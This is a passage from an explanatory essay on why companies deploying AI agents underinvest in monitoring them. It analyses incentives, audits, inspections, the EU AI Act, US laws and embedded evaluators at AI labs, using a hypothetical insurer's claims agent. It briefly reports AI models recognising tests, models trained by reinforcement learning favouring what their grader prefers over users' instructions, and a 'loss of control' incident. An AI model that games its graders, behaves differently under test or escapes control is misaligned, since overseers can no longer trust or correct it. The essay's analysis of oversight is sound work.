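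Outsiders can also easily see a pause and give the company credit for it. Day-to-day monitoring is much less visible, and Stein's model suggests that companies under pressure first cut the spending outsiders can't see. A company could cancel a major release for safety reasons and still have too few people reading alerts. Pauses are therefore better evidence of how companies respond to dangers they know about than of how hard they look for others.

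In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. This is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, because the policy itself mentions competitors.

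But Anthropic kept monitoring its models. Its revised policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, which may produce more information about the models than before. The policy makes a weaker promise to act on that information, but this did not determine how Anthropic would behave. In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

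In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry slow down together. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, while Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI models, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". A company that would lose little by slowing down alone would have less reason to ask its rivals to join it, so the proposal is some evidence that Anthropic feels competitive pressure. However, a company that felt no such pressure would also benefit from slower rivals.

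## What would keep a sponsor monitoring?

Even if every AI developer slowed down, Larkfield's operations manager would still get a bonus for closing claims and no reward for checking the claims agent. Larkfield could change how it pays her, give decisions about monitoring to someone else, or have someone check up on her. These options all assume that the owners want the agent monitored. If they don't, because most of the harm falls on other people, the pressure to monitor it has to come from outside the company.

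### Changing the bonus

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplest model, even a tiny closure bonus crowds out monitoring, so Larkfield would have to scrap the bonus, and throughput would then fall from 45 hours a week to 34. In practice, Larkfield could probably reduce the bonus instead, because a manager who takes some pride in the agent's accuracy might respond by checking more. But claims would still take longer, which matters to a family waiting for money after a flood.

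Larkfield could instead keep the bonus and charge her for mistakes. Suppose she earns €1 for each closed claim, or €10,000 a quarter, and Larkfield wants every wrong decision to cost her €10. It can't find them all, so it investigates a random 200 of the 10,000 claims and deducts €500 for each wrong one, since each sampled claim stands for 50. In the flood quarter, when the agent gets 4.8% of claims wrong, she should expect to lose €4,800. If she halved the errors on flood claims, the rate would fall to 3.3% and she could expect to keep €1,500 more. But chance differences in which claims are sampled would typically move the deduction by about €1,500 too. This makes her bonus less distorted but riskier, the trade-off Baker described.

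This should make her care how the agent decides. But it won't persuade her to spend €40,000 of her budget on monitoring, and it does little about the rare €4 million loss.

### Holding back pay

Deferred pay is meant for losses that emerge after a manager has collected her bonus. Larkfield would hold back part of her pay for several years and cancel it if a loss emerged. With a clawback, it could also reclaim money it had already paid her.

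Monitoring is worthwhile for the manager only if she expects to bear at least half of later losses, and she currently expects to bear 20%. Suppose this is because there is a 40% chance that a loss will emerge while Larkfield can still penalise her, and a 50% chance that she will then get the blame. If Larkfield deferred her pay until 90% of losses would have emerged, her share would rise to 0.9 × 0.5 = 45%, which is still too low. Larkfield would also have to make her responsible for monitoring in writing, so that she couldn't easily blame the developer. If that raised the chance of blame to 60%, her share would be 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%, and she would monitor.

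However, she can't lose more pay than she has. Half of a €4 million loss is €2 million, and a department head is unlikely to have nearly that much at stake. If Larkfield held back €100,000, monitoring would cut her chance of losing it by two percentage points a quarter, which is worth €2,000 to her. Deferral therefore suits senior executives with very large bonuses, or losses that are smaller and more common.

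Delaying the manager's reward until Larkfield can find out how well she did could also make the money matter less to her. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) reports an experiment in which Indian loan officers assessed applications under different pay schemes. Strong rewards for good decisions made the officers screen applicants more carefully and lend more profitably, but deferring the reward weakened this effect.

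Clawback can also come too late. Employees at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure from sales targets, opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. After this became public in 2016, the board cancelled or reclaimed tens of millions of dollars of senior executives' pay. That may have warned other executives, but the risk of losing pay had not made Wells Fargo's executives stop the practice.

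### Budgets and reporting lines

If the owners let the manager spend the €40,000 only on monitoring, she no longer saves money by neglecting to monitor the agent. The budget should grow with the agent's workload. At 10,000 claims a quarter, €40,000 is €4 a claim, so 20,000 claims would need €80,000. If the budget stayed the same, the share of decisions checked would fall by half without anyone deciding to cut it.

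A protected budget guarantees that money is spent on monitoring, but the manager could still neglect the work by assigning her weakest staff to it or borrowing the reviewers when claims pile up. She would be most tempted to borrow them after a flood, when they are most useful for both claims and monitoring.

She would find this harder if the reviewers reported to somebody else, such as a risk committee of the board. If they report to her, she influences their promotions and can decide which files they read. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent the risk management function was at American bank holding companies. Companies that scored higher before the 2007–2009 financial crisis were less exposed to rare, large losses during it and had fewer bad loans. This is encouraging for Larkfield, because rare, large losses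 are the ones its manager has most reason to ignore. The study doesn't prove that independence caused the difference, since cautious banks might both hire strong risk managers and lend carefully.

Wells Fargo shows what can go wrong when risk staff answer to the head of the business they oversee, as they did in its retail bank, where the false accounts originated. An investigation by the company's own directors, published in 2017, criticised a decentralised structure in which the company deferred heavily to the executives running each business.

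Independent reviewers have weaknesses too. They know less about the daily work, and the manager's staff may stop telling them things. They may also be too cautious, because a reviewer who suspends a sound agent for a week will probably get less blame than one who misses a scandal. Yet if Larkfield lets them write reports but not suspend the agent, the manager can ignore them.

### When the monitoring score becomes a proxy

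Larkfield will want to know whether its reviewers are doing a good job, and the easiest measure is the number of alerts they close. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each alert closes 28 in a seven-hour day, while one who dismisses each alert after a minute closes 420. If Larkfield bases reviewers' pay on this number, it will repeat the mistake it made with claims.

Rewarding reviewers based on other simple counts creates different problems. Paying them for each fault they find gives them a reason to leave the agent's known faults unrepaired, and rewarding them for few alerts gives them a reason to make the monitor less sensitive.

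A better test is to plant cases with known answers. Larkfield could mix 40 flood claims into each reviewer's ordinary files, 20 that the agent had wrongly declined and 20 that it had correctly declined, and count how many of each she judged correctly. A reviewer who dismisses every alert would misjudge the 20 wrongly declined claims, and one who objects to everything would misjudge the other 20.

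This score is still a proxy, since it covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted files, as AI models can recognise tests, and they will try harder to do so the more their pay depends on the score.

### Unannounced inspections

The owners don't have to watch the manager all the time. An inspector could arrive without warning, choose some flood claims, and ask what she had done to check them. Economists often trace the reasoning behind this to Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment. The manager will monitor the agent if

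p × F > G,

where p is the chance of an inspection, F is the penalty for neglect, and G is what she gains by neglecting the work. In the earlier figures, G is €24,000 a quarter. If an inspector comes in one quarter out of four, the penalty has to be more than €96,000. If he comes in one out of ten, it has to be more than €240,000.

That version assumes that the inspector always recognises neglect and never accuses a careful manager. If he penalises a neglectful manager with probability d and a careful one with probability e, the condition becomes

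p × (d − e) × F > G.

If inspections take place in one quarter out of four, d is 80% and e is 10%, the penalty has to exceed about €137,000. A careful manager also risks this penalty, so careful people may not want the job. If the inspector only checks whether somebody opened the logs, d equals e, because a neglectful manager can open them too, and no penalty is large enough.

Larkfield probably couldn't impose a penalty of €137,000 on a department head, but it could combine inspections with a protected budget. Suppose the budget reduces her gain from neglect to €5,000 a quarter, the value of the reviewers' time she can still borrow. If the most she can lose is a €30,000 bonus, the chance of inspection has to be at least

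5,000 / (0.7 × 30,000) = 24%.

An inspection about one quarter in four would therefore be enough. At €8,000 a visit, this would cost Larkfield €2,000 a quarter on average.

The inspections have to be unpredictable, or the manager will monitor the agent only when she expects one. The owners also have to keep paying for them. If the inspections work, the inspector will find very little, and after two years of finding little, someone will probably suggest ending them to save money.

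### The EU AI Act's duties for sponsors

All of these remedies depend on owners wanting them. The EU AI Act instead places a legal duty to monitor on sponsors of "high-risk" AI systems, whom it calls deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how the system operates and keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

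The duty to suspend addresses the problem of reviewers who can see a fault but not act on it. But the sponsor only has to monitor "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the provider writes, perhaps without thinking about floods. A manager who never opens the flood files may also never have reason to think anything is wrong.

These duties don't apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up authorities. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The dates are fixed, so sponsors shouldn't expect another delay if the standards are late again. The duties have not changed,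 according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

In general, the Act will cover a system already in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A sponsor could therefore avoid the duties by installing its system in November 2027 and making no significant changes to the design after that.

Larkfield would probably avoid them anyway, because the list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not home insurance claims. A benefits agency's flood-payment agent would be much more likely to be covered, since the list also includes eligibility for essential public benefits.

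Even a life insurer would not have to set up a separate monitoring process, because financial institutions fulfil the duty to monitor by following the governance rules in financial services law. This could become a loophole if those rules have little to do with AI, but it also means the monitoring would be seen by supervisors who already examine how firms manage risk. In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin will supervise AI in regulated financial services, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

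### American laws and the White House accord

The main new American measures target developers, so they would affect Larkfield only indirectly. They could still help Larkfield, because the developer holds most of the evidence about the agent's internal objective.

In July 2026, Illinois adopted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires the largest developers of advanced AI models to hire an independent third party for an annual audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that similar laws in California and New York lack this requirement. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later and apply only to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

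Illinois Senate Democrats say that the auditors will check compliance with the law and that developers must publish redacted reports. An auditor could therefore approve a developer that follows its published safety procedures without finding out what objectives its models in effect pursue.

The fines are also small. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 18 hours' worth. An annual audit makes p equal to 1 in the inspection condition, but even if the auditor finds every violation, the fine for a first violation exceeds the gain only if the violation saves the developer less than $1 million. Bad publicity may matter more to the developer than the fine.

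SB 315 also creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who report safety concerns. These measures might help employees like the two who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring.

California has concentrated on regulating auditors. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813, which governs how outside organisations verify that AI systems comply with state law, CIO Dive reports. An earlier version of AB 1405 prohibited conflicts of interest and had a state agency manage reports of auditors' misconduct, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. A registry can help firms find competent auditors and exclude bad ones, but it doesn't make anyone order an audit.

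The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, has a structure much like the one Larkfield needs. Each company is supposed to have controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from them. But the accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing.

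It has become somewhat more specific since then. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by that date. The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but the companies face no legal penalty for breaking one.

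Courts may put more pressure on some of them. California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These allegations are so far unproven.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

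In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such arrangements, but it has a good point, since OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

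On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms of METR's work at Anthropic differ from those of Apollo's work at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
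| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and some employees |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions | It can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
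| Evaluator's reply | Can publicly question redactions | Can explain how redactions limit its conclusions |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* details METR's access, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives Apollo's terms. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less than it gives METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

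Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics say that OpenAI's programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

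These limits matter a great deal for finding out whether a company neglects its monitoring. Logs record what an agent did, but internal messages may show who saw a warning and why they carried on. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Six people also can't read everything. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examiners, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). A small team could still keep a company careful if its staff couldn't predict what the team would check next. Larkfield's inspector doesn't have to visit every quarter for the same reason. METR can set its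 own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but the two agreed beforehand that its first assessment would cover that run, so OpenAI has less reason to worry about what METR might find elsewhere.

The most useful findings for a sponsor would be about how training shapes a model's objective. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the system grading them prefers over users' instructions. Larkfield could never have discovered this from its claim files. But METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, so it won't find out how Anthropic's model treats flood victims.

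### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and one that upsets a company might not get access again. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

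METR and Redwood Research have acknowledged this kind of pressure. They stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack, but said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

Money can create the same pressure. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to embed evaluators and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

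There is good evidence from pollution auditing that changing who pays the auditor can help. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system on a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

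AI regulators could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily once there were enough qualified evaluators. Repeating the measurements would be harder. A second technician can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but two competent teams could examine the same model and honestly disagree about its objectives.

### Cost, paperwork and privacy

Sponsors often object that monitoring rules cost too much. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that complying with the Act would cost between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. If Larkfield had to comply, the higher figure would be about a quarter of the €160,000 a year that it spends on monitoring in the earlier example. It would add about €1 to the cost of each of Larkfield's 40,000 claims a year, compared with about €20 per claim for an insurer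 with 2,000. The objection is therefore much stronger for small sponsors, and regulators could reasonably ask less of them where less harm is possible. Small sponsors could also share a monitoring service, although it would then miss the same kinds of problems for all of them.

Rules can also produce paperwork instead of monitoring. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that firms preparing for Article 26 point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It says the real evidence is a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Many mid-sized companies also can't prove that their record-keeping policies cover their AI systems. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by asking Larkfield for the last ten decisions in which a reviewer overruled the agent, and then visiting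 some of the customers, because a sponsor would find a repaired kitchen much harder to fake than a policy document.

Privacy is a more difficult objection, because a claim file can contain a customer's bank details, medical history and photographs of her home. When Larkfield's own reviewers check a decision, they read the same file the agent used, so the customer loses little extra privacy and may get money she was owed. She loses more if the file goes to the developer or an outside auditor. Larkfield could remove names and send only the disputed decisions, but if the river flooded one small village, the photographs alone might identify her. It would be safer for the auditor to read such files at Larkfield's office and take away only the results.
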